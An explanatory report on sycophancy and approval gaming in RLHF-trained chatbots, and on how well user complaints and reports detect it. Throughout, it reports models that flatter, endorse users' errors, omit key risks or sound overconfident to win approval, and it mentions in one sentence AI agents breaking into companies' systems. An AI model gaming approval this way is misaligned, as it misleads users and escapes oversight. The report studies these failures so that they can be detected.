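# Which forms of approval gaming large user populations can notice

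## Approval gaming and the case for catching it through mass use

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next. Because prediction alone does not make a good assistant, developers add a second stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they rate highly. This works because people usually approve of good answers, but when their approval doesn't match an answer's quality, training follows the approval. *Approval gaming* is behaviour that wins human approval without the quality that approval should measure, and that training on approval tends to reinforce. The best-studied kind is *sycophancy*, which means flattering, agreeing with or validating a user beyond what the facts support. A model can also game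 approval by sounding more certain than it should or by leaving out bad news.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

RLHF usually starts with raters comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Raters cannot judge every answer produced in later training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices and use it to score answers. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other. If raters pick A over B 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much from its starting point.

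Live products supply a further signal. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward based on those clicks to a GPT-4o update, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers.

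A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the total to one, where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a user states a false belief, raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, and all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections another. A model that initially agreed in half of its answers will agree in 60% of them at β = 1 and in 88% at β = 5. If raters prefer correction, training reduces agreement instead. If the model almost always gives the correct answer to begin with, whatever the user believes, there is very little sycophancy for training to amplify.

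To test whether actual reward models score agreement or correction higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and mostly scored the correcting answers higher on the rest.

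A rater may prefer a wrong answer because agreement feels more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture from the second possibility that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They did not test this, but it matters here because users who give a thumbs-up are judging answers to their own prompts.

Data on human preferences only partly support the idea that models learn to flatter because people like it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded answers from three public collections of human choices. Preferred answers were more agreeable than their rivals more often than they were less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result in all three collections. The margin was often largest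 where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

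Approval can also come from a language model that grades answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy, and had a model write the criteria without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness still rewarded answers that "validate their views". After 1,000 steps of training, a small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the criteria stressed these values, and in 36.9% when they stressed the opposite values. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The pressure towards agreement is therefore real but uneven, and it depends a good deal on who gives the approval and what they think they are judging.

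### Gaming and plain error

Models also make mistakes that nobody rewards. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a law has usually just got it wrong. A wrong answer counts as gaming only if approval selects for it. Finding out whether it does usually requires a comparison, because a single transcript is rarely enough.

One test is to vary the amount of optimisation, since a fault that comes from approval should grow as the model gets better at winning approval. Shapira and colleagues did this with best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means more optimisation. As N rose, agreement with the user's mistake increased on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and decreased on prompts where it was higher for correction. If the fault were only a gap in knowledge, there would be no reason to expect that split.

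Another comparison varies what the user wants to hear. Researchers ask a question neutrally, then again with the user's opinion attached, and check whether the answer changes. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else changed little. This shows that the effect depends on the profile describing the user, but not that training on approval caused it.

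Movement towards the user can also be ordinary courtesy or a sensible change of mind. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for telling these from sycophancy. A response is sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, such as a belief or a leading question, the response shifted towards that cue, and the shift damaged what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction or a relevant alternative. Warmth alone does not qualify, and neither does updating on new evidence. They have tried the rule on only 48 items so far. Because the rule requires a cue, it would also miss some approval gaming. A confident tone, for example, can please nearly everyone without any cue from the user. Varying the optimisation is the better test for faults of that sort.

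Many studies of chatbot users do neither. They plant or find a fault and measure whether people notice it, whatever its cause. These studies are still useful here because a reader sees the same text whether the fault came from ignorance or training. But they probably make detection look easier than it is. Raters mark down the faults they spot, so the faults that survive training on approval tend to be ones people miss.

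### How much the word "sycophancy" covers

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for very different behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by what the model defers to (the user's position, or the user as a person) and by whether it does so openly. The number in brackets is how many papers studied each behaviour, and one paper can count in several cells.

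| What the model defers to | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| A claim one can verify | Abandons a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) |
| An opinion or preference | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Favours it through framing, hedging or selective evidence (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises or flatters (12) | Defers, or quietly lowers the standard (1) |
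| The user's feelings | Endorses them, warranted or not (11) | Comforts, and avoids feedback that might hurt (5) |

Most research covers the top left corner, where an answer key exists and scoring is easy. Ye and colleagues point out that the implicit forms are harder to detect because they contain no clear point of disagreement.

How sycophantic a model appears can depend on which form of sycophancy is tested. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on the SycEval benchmark, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice.

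Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers in the area, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem and 88.7% that RLHF or preference learning is its main cause, though the claim about cause is informed opinion rather than a measurement. They agreed much less about what counts as sycophancy. On a scale from −3 to +3, open flattery and similar behaviour towards the person averaged 1.15, while implicit versions, such as a deferential tone or softened feedback, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Ordinary users are unlikely to report these implicit behaviours as faults if specialists hesitate to call them that.

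### The argument for early release

Developers cannot write a test for every way a model might please people instead of serving them. One response is to release the model and learn from how it behaves in use. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains the reasoning. OpenAI used to expect advanced AI to arrive in one jump, which would justify outsized caution with present systems, and it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for this reason. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn how to make the next system safe from real use of the current one.

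OpenAI has held to this position since. Chief executive Sam Altman had already told a Stanford audience that the company ships imperfect products but keeps "a very tight feedback loop" (STVP, 2024). In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he counted the strategy among the company's best decisions and said it had become the industry standard. Altman (2026) repeated the commitment in April in *Our principles*. In November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of several companies, he defended the strategy again at the New York Times DealBook Summit. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he treated the break-ins as lessons and said contact with reality is the only way the company knows to make the technology safe.

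The argument is strong for approval gaming. A chatbot that overpraises a business plan does limited harm now, and it is better to find the habit there than in a later system with more responsibility. A fault that turns up once in 100,000 conversations will almost certainly escape a test of 1,000, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases in that time. Users also know things about their own affairs that a hired rater does not, and they live with the results. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its own evaluations can miss.

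OpenAI allows that some future models may be too risky for general release and may go only to trusted users, and that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. Altman adds that iterative deployment is not the only safety strategy. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, is among the critics. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks the reasoning makes the company favour release unless the danger is immediate and beyond dispute. Most of OpenAI's argument concerns misuse and giving society time to adapt, and those reasons could hold even if users never noticed a gamed answer.

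A narrower claim for mass use is that it can catch gamed answers. *Deployment-based detection* means finding a model's faults after release from complaints, ratings, public posts and usage data. Its *coverage* is the share of gaming, weighted by form and frequency, that it would bring to the developer's attention. If ten users a day get gamed answers and all of them are satisfied, those cases add nothing to coverage.

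### Who could recognise a gamed answer

Suppose someone plans to open a bakery that sells bread by annual subscription and asks a chatbot to review the business plan. The chatbot could game the user's approval in at least four ways.

A model seeking approval might call an average plan brilliant and its author a born entrepreneur. This is *user-visible* gaming because an ordinary user can recognise the excessive praise from the answer alone, though some will enjoy it anyway.

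Or the review might be sober in tone but repeat, without questioning it, the plan's assumption that nine in ten subscribers will renew every year. A friend who read the exchange would probably ask where that figure came from, but the baker already believes it and sees only a second opinion that agrees. This kind of gaming is *third-party-visible*, meaning that an ordinary outsider who reads the exchange can recognise it, though the person being answered usually cannot.

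The review might instead add a profit forecast that counts a full year of prepaid subscriptions as income in the first month, before the bakery has baked most of the bread. An accountant would object at once, but the table looks professional, and neither the baker nor the friend has any reason to question it. This fault is *expert-visible*, meaning that recognising it takes specialist knowledge or a test with a known answer. As before, it counts as gaming rather than plain error only if approval selects for it, which may well happen if people prefer one confident figure to an honest range.

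Finally, the review might contain only true statements but leave out the main risk, a clause that lets the landlord end the lease at three months' notice. A lawyer would have found the clause in minutes, but the baker doesn't look for omissions and nobody else reads the review. Such an answer is *unchecked*, meaning that no one examines it in practice, whether or not an examiner could have recognised the fault.

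These classes do not match the categories in Ye and colleagues' table. The gushing review belongs among their explicit forms and the silent acceptance of a premise among the implicit ones, but the bad forecast fits nowhere in the table because it does not defer to anything the baker said. The classes depend on circumstances as well as on the text. An accountant who is shown the review can recognise the fault in the forecast, but if the baker files the review unread, even the gushing praise goes unchecked.

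## The steps between a gamed answer and a detected one

A developer learns about a gamed answer from its users only if someone checks the answer, recognises the fault and reports it. The report must then stand out among everything else the developer receives.

Public health officials face the same problem when they count food poisoning. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2011) describes a surveillance chain in which the sick person has to see a doctor and give a sample, the laboratory has to test for the right germ and find it, and someone has to report the result. Losses compound from step to step. About 35% of people with bloody diarrhoea sought care and 36% of those gave a sample, so samples from roughly 13% reached a laboratory. For milder cases the shares were 18% and 19%, which leaves about 3%.

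They also vary widely between diseases. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated that in 2019 there were about 53 actual infections with *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhoea, for each confirmed one. The figure was only 1.7 for invasive listeriosis, which is so severe that they assumed 90% of patients seek care. Ranking diseases by confirmed cases alone would therefore badly understate how common *Campylobacter* infections are.

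Officials can correct for this because they also survey the general population about recent illness, including people who never saw a doctor. A developer that has only complaints cannot, so it can't tell whether a fault that draws few complaints is rare or whether users rarely notice it.

### From occurrences to reports

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for chatbots:

R = N × c × r × s

R is the expected number of reports per day. N is the number of times one form of gaming occurs per day, c is the share of those answers that someone checks, r is the share of checked answers in which the checker recognises the fault, and s is the share of recognised faults that someone reports.

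Checking here means doing what gives a person a real chance of seeing the fault. For flattery, reading the answer is enough, so c is close to 1. To check the profit forecast in the bakery review, the baker would have to rebuild the table or show it to an accountant. An omission is even harder to check, because nothing in the text prompts the baker to look for it. The baker would have to go back to the lease to find the clause the review left out.

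Recognition depends on who checks. If only accountants check forecasts, r is the rate at which accountants spot the error, which is probably far higher than the rate for all users. In experiments where researchers give people an answer and ask them to look for faults, everyone checks, so the result estimates only r. Multiplying it by N would greatly overstate the number of faults that users find in ordinary use.

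Reporting can fail even when the fault is obvious and serious. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening skin reaction, usually to a drug. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety* (2025) explains that people fail to report drug reactions because they don't know that they can, find it difficult, think the reaction is minor or fear the consequences. Fear probably matters less with chatbots, but the other reasons apply well, and someone who notices an overblown compliment can simply ignore it.

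The share of problems that people report also changes over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers 20,854 German reports, warns that reporting may depend on how severe a reaction is, how new the drug is and whether the media have taken an interest. Complaints about a chatbot could also double after a news story, even if its answers hadn't changed.

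### What people can judge before use, after use or never

Economists have an older account of why recognition fails. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished *search goods*, whose quality a buyer can judge by inspection before buying, from *experience goods*, whose quality shows only in use. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples of credence goods.

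A good outcome does not tell the buyer of a credence good whether the treatment was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) give the example of a car that needs only a small motor adjustment in their review of the field, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs just as well, and the driver cannot tell that the expensive repair was unnecessary. Too little treatment is easier to notice, at least when the car breaks down again.

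A chatbot's answer can contain all three kinds of quality. A reader can judge its tone immediately, but has to run its code to find out whether it crashes. Much advice about money, health or law is a credence good, which users may be unable to judge even after acting on it. The finance professor Pawan Jain makes this argument about money in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*. Jain imagines Suzy, a 63-year-old who asks a chatbot when to start drawing her Social Security pension. The answer is confident and well organised, but it may have ignored her younger spouse's poor health, which can reverse the calculation. It may also have recommended a change to her savings that raises her Medicare premiums two years later. By then she may not connect the higher bill with the chatbot, so she may never report the answer even if she notices the loss.

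Jain also cites a 2025 survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% of 2,000 US adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Jain thinks this is probably an undercount because people can only report losses they noticed. That is plausible, but some respondents may have blamed the chatbot for ordinary bad luck.

The same service can be a credence good for one buyer and easy to judge for another. A patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite Swiss evidence that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ in other ways, such as their health, so better judgement may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap fits the idea that r depends on the reader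 as much as on the answer.

Customers could discipline a developer without reporting anything by moving to a better chatbot, and the move would show up in usage data. But they would first have to know which chatbot was better. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulates a market in which buyers cannot tell good AI systems from bad ones beforehand but do observe quality after use. Even then, one buyer's experience does little to reduce uncertainty about the next purchase, because the market is large. Treating AI as an experience good in this way is optimistic for a product like retirement advice, whose quality can be hard to judge even after use.

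Economists disagree about how well competition works for credence goods, largely because they start from different assumptions. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can keep experts honest if several conditions hold, including that customers can verify the treatment they received or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, assume that customers cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it, and find that no equilibrium is free of fraud. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played the expert sellers in simulated markets, and competition did not appear to keep them honest either.

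Unlike a fraudulent mechanic, who knows that the engine was fine, a chatbot's developer may have no idea that the advice was bad. But the user is in much the same position as the driver, and a developer that relies on users to find faults learns only about the faults they can recognize.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how the steps combine, though researchers have measured how often users check some kinds of answer and recognise faults in them. Suppose a chatbot update introduces three forms of gaming, each occurring 1,000,000 times a day. Users report one in every thousand faults they recognise, so s = 0.001 for all three forms.

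| Form | Share checked (c) | Share recognised (r) | Expected reports a day (R) | Users needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1 | 0.3 | 300 | No more than now |
| Wrong analysis | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 36 times as many |
| Omitted caveat | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 22,500 times as many |

The developer also receives an average of 100 unrelated complaints a day. If these arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, or 10 here. Factories that count defects commonly set their limit three standard deviations above the mean, a rule taught in Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015). With that limit, the alarm would go off at 130 complaints, 30 above the average, which would happen by chance less than once a year.

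Flattery raises the expected number of daily reports from 100 to 400, so the developer would know on the first day that something was wrong. Wrong analysis raises it to 105, which is well within ordinary variation, and the omitted caveat adds only one report every five days. The three forms are equally common and only flattery would be detected, so if they also matter equally, coverage is one third.

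The differences come entirely from checking and recognition. An instance of flattery is 1,500 times as likely to produce a report as an omitted caveat, with a factor of 100 from checking and a factor of 15 from recognition.

More users make detection easier. If the number of users grows k-fold and they behave as before, the expected reports grow to k × R, while the standard deviation of the unrelated complaints grows only with the square root of k. The excess needed to trigger the alarm is therefore 30√k, which the expected reports reach when k = (30/R)². For wrong analysis, that is (30/5)², or 36. The service would then receive 180 reports of wrong analysis a day among 3,600 unrelated complaints, whose standard deviation is 60. The alarm would still sound on only about half of days, because the average day would just reach the alarm limit.

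For the omitted caveat, k is (30/0.2)², or 22,500. That would mean 22.5 billion such answers a day, nearly three for every person alive. The developer could instead add up complaints over a longer period, which has the same effect on the arithmetic. Wrong analysis would then take 36 days to detect and the omitted caveat about 62 years. If c or r is zero, R stays at zero no matter how many people use the service or how long the developer waits.

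Improving recognition helps more than adding users. If twice as many checkers recognised the omitted caveat, reports of it would double while unrelated complaints stayed the same, and the required growth in users would fall by three quarters, to 5,625-fold. A more convenient complaint button that doubled every kind of report would only halve the required growth, because unrelated complaints would double too.

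The developer can also reduce the noise by sorting complaints by topic. If financial forecasts normally drew only one complaint a day, five extra would stand out. But this works only if users say what was wrong, since a thumbs-down with no comment gives the developer nothing to sort by.

This kind of alarm responds to change, which is why the example starts with an update. If the flattery had been there since launch, its 300 daily complaints would already be part of the average, and the developer would see a steady 400 complaints a day and no alarm. The developer could still read the complaints, which suggests a different rule.

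### When one demonstration is enough

A defender of early release could fairly object that a single reproducible example is enough to find a fault, even without a jump in complaints. If a user posts a conversation in which the chatbot leaves out a serious risk, and the developer repeats the prompt and keeps getting the same omission, the developer has found a real fault.

Drug regulators use both approaches. They use the term *signal* for information suggesting that a drug may be causing some harm. One or more reports of a suspected reaction can support a signal, according to *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders*. Statistical methods instead flag a drug when a reaction appears in its reports more often than expected. Pharmacists at Israel's health ministry review reports case by case, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*. Such review matters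 most for rare reactions because, as *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) notes, spontaneous reports may be the main or only source of information about harms that the trials missed. The paper also warns against overinterpreting these reports. A signal justifies an investigation, which is needed to prove that the drug caused the harm.

Under the new rule, if reports arrive independently at an expected rate of R a day, the chance of receiving at least one is 1 − e^(−R × days). The omitted caveat produces 0.2 expected reports a day, or 6 in 30 days, so the chance of a report in that time is 1 − e^(−6), or about 99.8%. It would have taken 62 years to set off the alarm under the old rule, but now it almost certainly produces a report within a month. Detection under this rule depends on whether the service has a few unusually attentive users,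 and a service with millions of users probably does.

Those six reports are mixed in with 3,000 unrelated ones. If staff read a random tenth of the pile, they have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the six. If the pile also includes the 9,000 flattery complaints, the six make up about one report in 2,000.

Staff who see a report may also fail to understand what was wrong with the answer. A user who writes "this ignored the break clause in my lease" has already found the omission, which is the hard part, and any competent member of staff can test the claim. A bare thumbs-down on the same answer leaves staff in about the same position as the baker, with a sober review in which every statement is true. If all six reports are bare thumbs-downs, and staff read every one but recognise omissions at the same 2% rate as users who check, they have about an 11% chance of identifying at least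 one.

Testing takes work too. Many complaints will be mistaken, including some from users annoyed that the chatbot rightly corrected them. Testing all 3,006 reports at half an hour each would take about 1,500 hours. A language model could remove much of that labour by doing the first reading in minutes, but it would still have to detect the omission.

A successful demonstration proves that the fault exists, but further tests have to establish how often it occurs and whether approval selects for it. For a serious fault, most of the difficulty is in learning that it exists.

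### When users miss the same thing

Both rules assume that users act independently, and both work less well when they don't. The square-root rule for noise holds only if the counts are independent, a condition that SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* states. Complaints about a chatbot often come in waves, after an outage or a widely shared post. Suppose such waves move the daily total by 10% in either direction, whatever the size of the service. The noise then grows as fast as the signal when users are added. Wrong analysis adds only 5% to the total and the omitted caveat 0.2%, so neither would stand out on a single day even with 22,500 times the users.

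Shared ignorance is a bigger problem for the demonstration rule. An average recognition rate of 2% could mean that each checker has an independent 2% chance of recognising any omitted caveat. It could also mean that every checker would recognise the same 2% of omitted caveats, such as a missing warning about a famous drug interaction, and none would recognise the other 98%.

If the chatbot omits a particular caveat 1,000,000 times a day, the expected number of reports is 0.2 a day in both cases. With separate chances, the developer has a 99.8% chance of at least one report within 30 days. With shared ignorance, there is a 2% chance that people recognise the caveat, in which case about 300 reports arrive in that time, and a 98% chance that none ever does. The formula for R gives the right average in both cases, but the average doesn't show whether more users would help.

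Real users fall somewhere in between, and they probably overlap a lot. People who have never studied accounting tend to make the same mistakes about prepaid income. They also rely on similar cues. Jain observes that people naturally take a confident, articulate answer for a competent one. If the chatbot gives thousands of bakers a similar polished forecast, their judgements are closer to one repeated judgement than to thousands of separate checks.

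Training on approval probably makes the overlap worse, because users who know about as much as the raters will tend to miss the same faults.

Dependence between users can also help. Once someone explains a fault in public, other users know what to look for, and both c and r can rise quickly. But someone has to recognise the fault first, which takes knowledge the other users lack. Growing from one million bakers to two million adds little of that knowledge, but a few accountants among the new users could expose the fault in the forecast to everyone.

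## Flattery and praise, which users recognise

A baker who reads "this is a brilliant plan" at the top of a review can doubt it immediately, even with only a rough idea of how good the plan is.

Repetition makes flattery even easier to notice. Suppose one question in five deserves to be called excellent. A user who gets that compliment once learns little from it. But if the chatbot calls ten unrelated questions in a row excellent, the chance that all ten deserved it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The user can tell, without judging any single question, that the praise doesn't depend on quality. Repetition rarely exposes wrong forecasts in this way, because each one has different figures and needs its own check.

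Flattery is also easy to show to other people. Two users can post screenshots side by side, and anyone, including the developer's staff, can see that a good question and a silly one got the same praise.

People can tell degrees of flattery apart. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people chatbot replies to conflicts at work and in private life. The replies came in five grades, from critical to effusive. Ratings of sycophancy rose with the grade, with an especially large jump from polite support to strong praise. Trust was highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise was heavy. However, participants were rating statements such as "The AI's praise felt performative or exaggerated", so they knew what to look for. The result is therefore better evidence of what people can recognise when asked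 than of what they notice by themselves.

Some overpraise is harder to judge, because whether praise is excessive depends on what is being praised. "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who gets a sum right, but not an engineer who does the same. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Sycophantic Praise*. They score the praise in a reply, P, and estimate the praise that the situation warrants, W, which is higher the more the user's contribution exceeds what would be expected of that user. The excess is max(0, P − W), so a reply with too little praise scores zero.

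By this measure GPT-5.4 overpraised in 15.1% of replies and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%, but the rate depended heavily on the subject: Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies to chemistry questions and 41.9% of replies to moral reasoning. Someone who gets a chemistry question wrong can look up the answer, but a reflection on a moral dilemma has no answer key, so its author may well believe a reply that calls it "nuanced". Even two teachers with decades of classroom experience agreed only moderately about which replies overpraised (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Users can notice gushing but may miss slightly generous praise for work they are proud of.

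### How Reddit users caught it

The fullest record of users noticing sycophancy without a researcher's prompting comes from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched the forum with 73 terms and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users from July to December 2025. They read these and sorted the ways people said they had noticed sycophancy into four groups.

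The simplest method was to spot stock phrases. Users listed openings such as "Beautiful", "Perfect" and "Absolutely phenomenal question", and closing offers that begin "Would you like me to". One user, who just wanted the answer, complained that technical answers always started by admiring the question. Spotting phrases takes no effort, but it only works for flattery, and it would stop working if a developer trained the phrases away, even if the model still tended to agree with users.

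Other users tested the chatbot on things they already knew. A startup founder proposed business ideas with deliberate flaws, and ChatGPT supported every one. Others submitted writing whose quality they knew, or pretended to be someone else. Besides flattery, these tests expose uncritical agreement, and they would also expose a wrong analysis if the user knew the right one. But they only work on subjects the user already knows well, where the user needs the least help.

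A third group compared ChatGPT's answers with books, web searches and other chatbots. Some found that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. Comparison can reveal errors and omissions as well as flattery, even when the user doesn't already know the answer. But a disagreement only shows that at least one source is wrong, and chatbots trained in similar ways may share a fault. Comparing versions from memory is less reliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, but OpenAI had withdrawn an April update for sycophancy.

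Finally, users noticed contradictions. ChatGPT changed sides when they rephrased a question, and one user saw this with dental care, car problems and technical specifications. Researchers test for sycophancy in much the same way. This method is the best of the four for detecting quiet agreement, because it shows the answer changing to match the user's view even when the user doesn't know which answer is right. It can't catch a fault that stays the same however the question is phrased, such as a caveat the model always leaves out. Some contradictions will also be random, since chatbots' answers vary even when the question doesn't.

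Three of the four methods can detect more than flattery, but all three take extra work, which people mostly do when something has already made them suspicious. Heavy praise can make them suspicious, but a sober answer that happens to agree with them doesn't.

Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, give examples of users who needed an outside search or hindsight to notice faults in the substance of a response. The examples come from the same collection of posts, so they are not independent evidence. One user asked for research on both sides of a contested topic and was told that no documentation supported the conservative side, then searched and found plenty of peer-reviewed work that did. Another described a conflict with a colleague, got full support for every suspicion, and realised only later that the suspicions were unfounded.

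None of this shows how often users notice flattery. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are likely to be younger, more Western and more technically minded than users in general, as Noshin and colleagues acknowledge. Their percentages come from counting words across the whole collection, which they gathered using search terms that included "letter", "press" and "conversation" as well as "flattery". For example, they put discussion of custom instructions against sycophancy at 7.97%, but the other 92% includes a lot of discussion that isn't about sycophancy.

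The larger gap is that the collection leaves out almost everyone who noticed nothing, because a user who believed the praise had no reason to post about it. The posts therefore show how users recognise flattery, but they can't give the recognition rate r.

### The same agreement with and without compliments

On Reddit, flattery and agreement usually occur together, so one can't tell which made people suspicious. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) separated them in an experiment with 224 American adults. Each participant discussed autonomous vehicles with one of four chatbots, all built on GPT-4o and using the same background material.

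The four chatbots differed in whether they adapted to the participant's opinion and in their tone. Two practised *stance adaptation*, which means shifting a stated opinion towards the user's. They opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's view, then gave supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. The other two kept presenting both sides whatever the participant thought. Within each pair, one chatbot was warm and full of praise and the other was neutral and professional.

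Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that the chatbot was pretending in order to please its users. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get a perceived authenticity score from 1 to 7, where higher means more genuine.

| Manner | Shifts towards the user's view | Keeps giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

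Adapting to the user lowered authenticity by 0.48 points when combined with compliments, but raised it by 0.38 points without them. Averaged across both conditions, adaptation made no significant difference (p = 0.81) because the two effects largely cancelled out.

The reversal is statistically significant but small (p = 0.033, partial eta squared = 0.02). The combination of manner and stance explains about 2% of the variation in authenticity not explained by the other factors. The evidence for either gap alone is weaker than the evidence for the difference between them. Based on the published standard errors, the gaps are about 1.7 and 1.3 standard errors wide, below the usual threshold for significance of about 2.

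The results for trust are less direct, because Sun and Wang estimated only the part of the effect that passes through authenticity. Through authenticity, adaptation lowered trust when it came with compliments and raised it when it didn't. The difference was 0.16 points for trust in the chatbot's competence, 0.14 for emotional trust and 0.12 for the intention to keep using the chatbot. All three 95% intervals exclude zero, but the first barely does (−0.37 to −0.01).

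Participants also felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot adapted to them, and this was associated with higher trust in its competence. Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social partner, which raised trust too. So although the flattering chatbot seemed less authentic, it is not clear that people trusted it less overall.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence that tone, rather than substance, makes people suspicious. Both adapting chatbots were instructed to tell only the user's side of the story, yet the neutral one seemed more genuine than the balanced chatbot. It should have seemed less genuine if one-sidedness made people suspicious.

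Participants' written comments suggest why. Of those who had the flattering, adapting chatbot, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 56 people, so nearly half of this group expressed scepticism. The worked example earlier in this report assumed that 30% of users recognise flattery, which looks reasonable for flattery this heavy. However, the survey may have prompted some of the scepticism by asking whether the chatbot was pretending.

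A 26-year-old who used the neutral adapting chatbot also noticed that it agreed with him, but he didn't recognise this as a fault. He didn't think it was programmed to agree, and said, "I think I was making good points".

That makes one part of the university's summary a little too strong. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), the shifting opinions became much less noticeable once the compliments were gone. Participants in the experiment did rate the adapting chatbots as more adaptable than the others, 4.58 against 4.01, but Sun and Wang do not report these ratings separately for each manner. They do show that whether the agreement seemed sincere depended on the chatbot's manner.

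*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with two studies in which 586 people read somebody else's conversation with a chatbot about a moral or personal matter. The more flattery and eagerness to please readers saw, the less they trusted the chatbot (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01 and 0.02), though readers did notice it. In the first study, they scored the agreeable chatbots at 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement and the challenging ones at 2.70. These are only correlations, but the pattern held for readers who had no opinion of their own at stake.

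Sun and Wang's experiment covers only one topic, self-driving cars, which they picked because people were evenly split on it. The technology has real advantages and risks, so a chatbot could take either side without saying anything false. Participants might have been quicker to object if it had contradicted a fact they knew. Results could also differ for party politics, where people may hold firmer views and watch more closely for bias.

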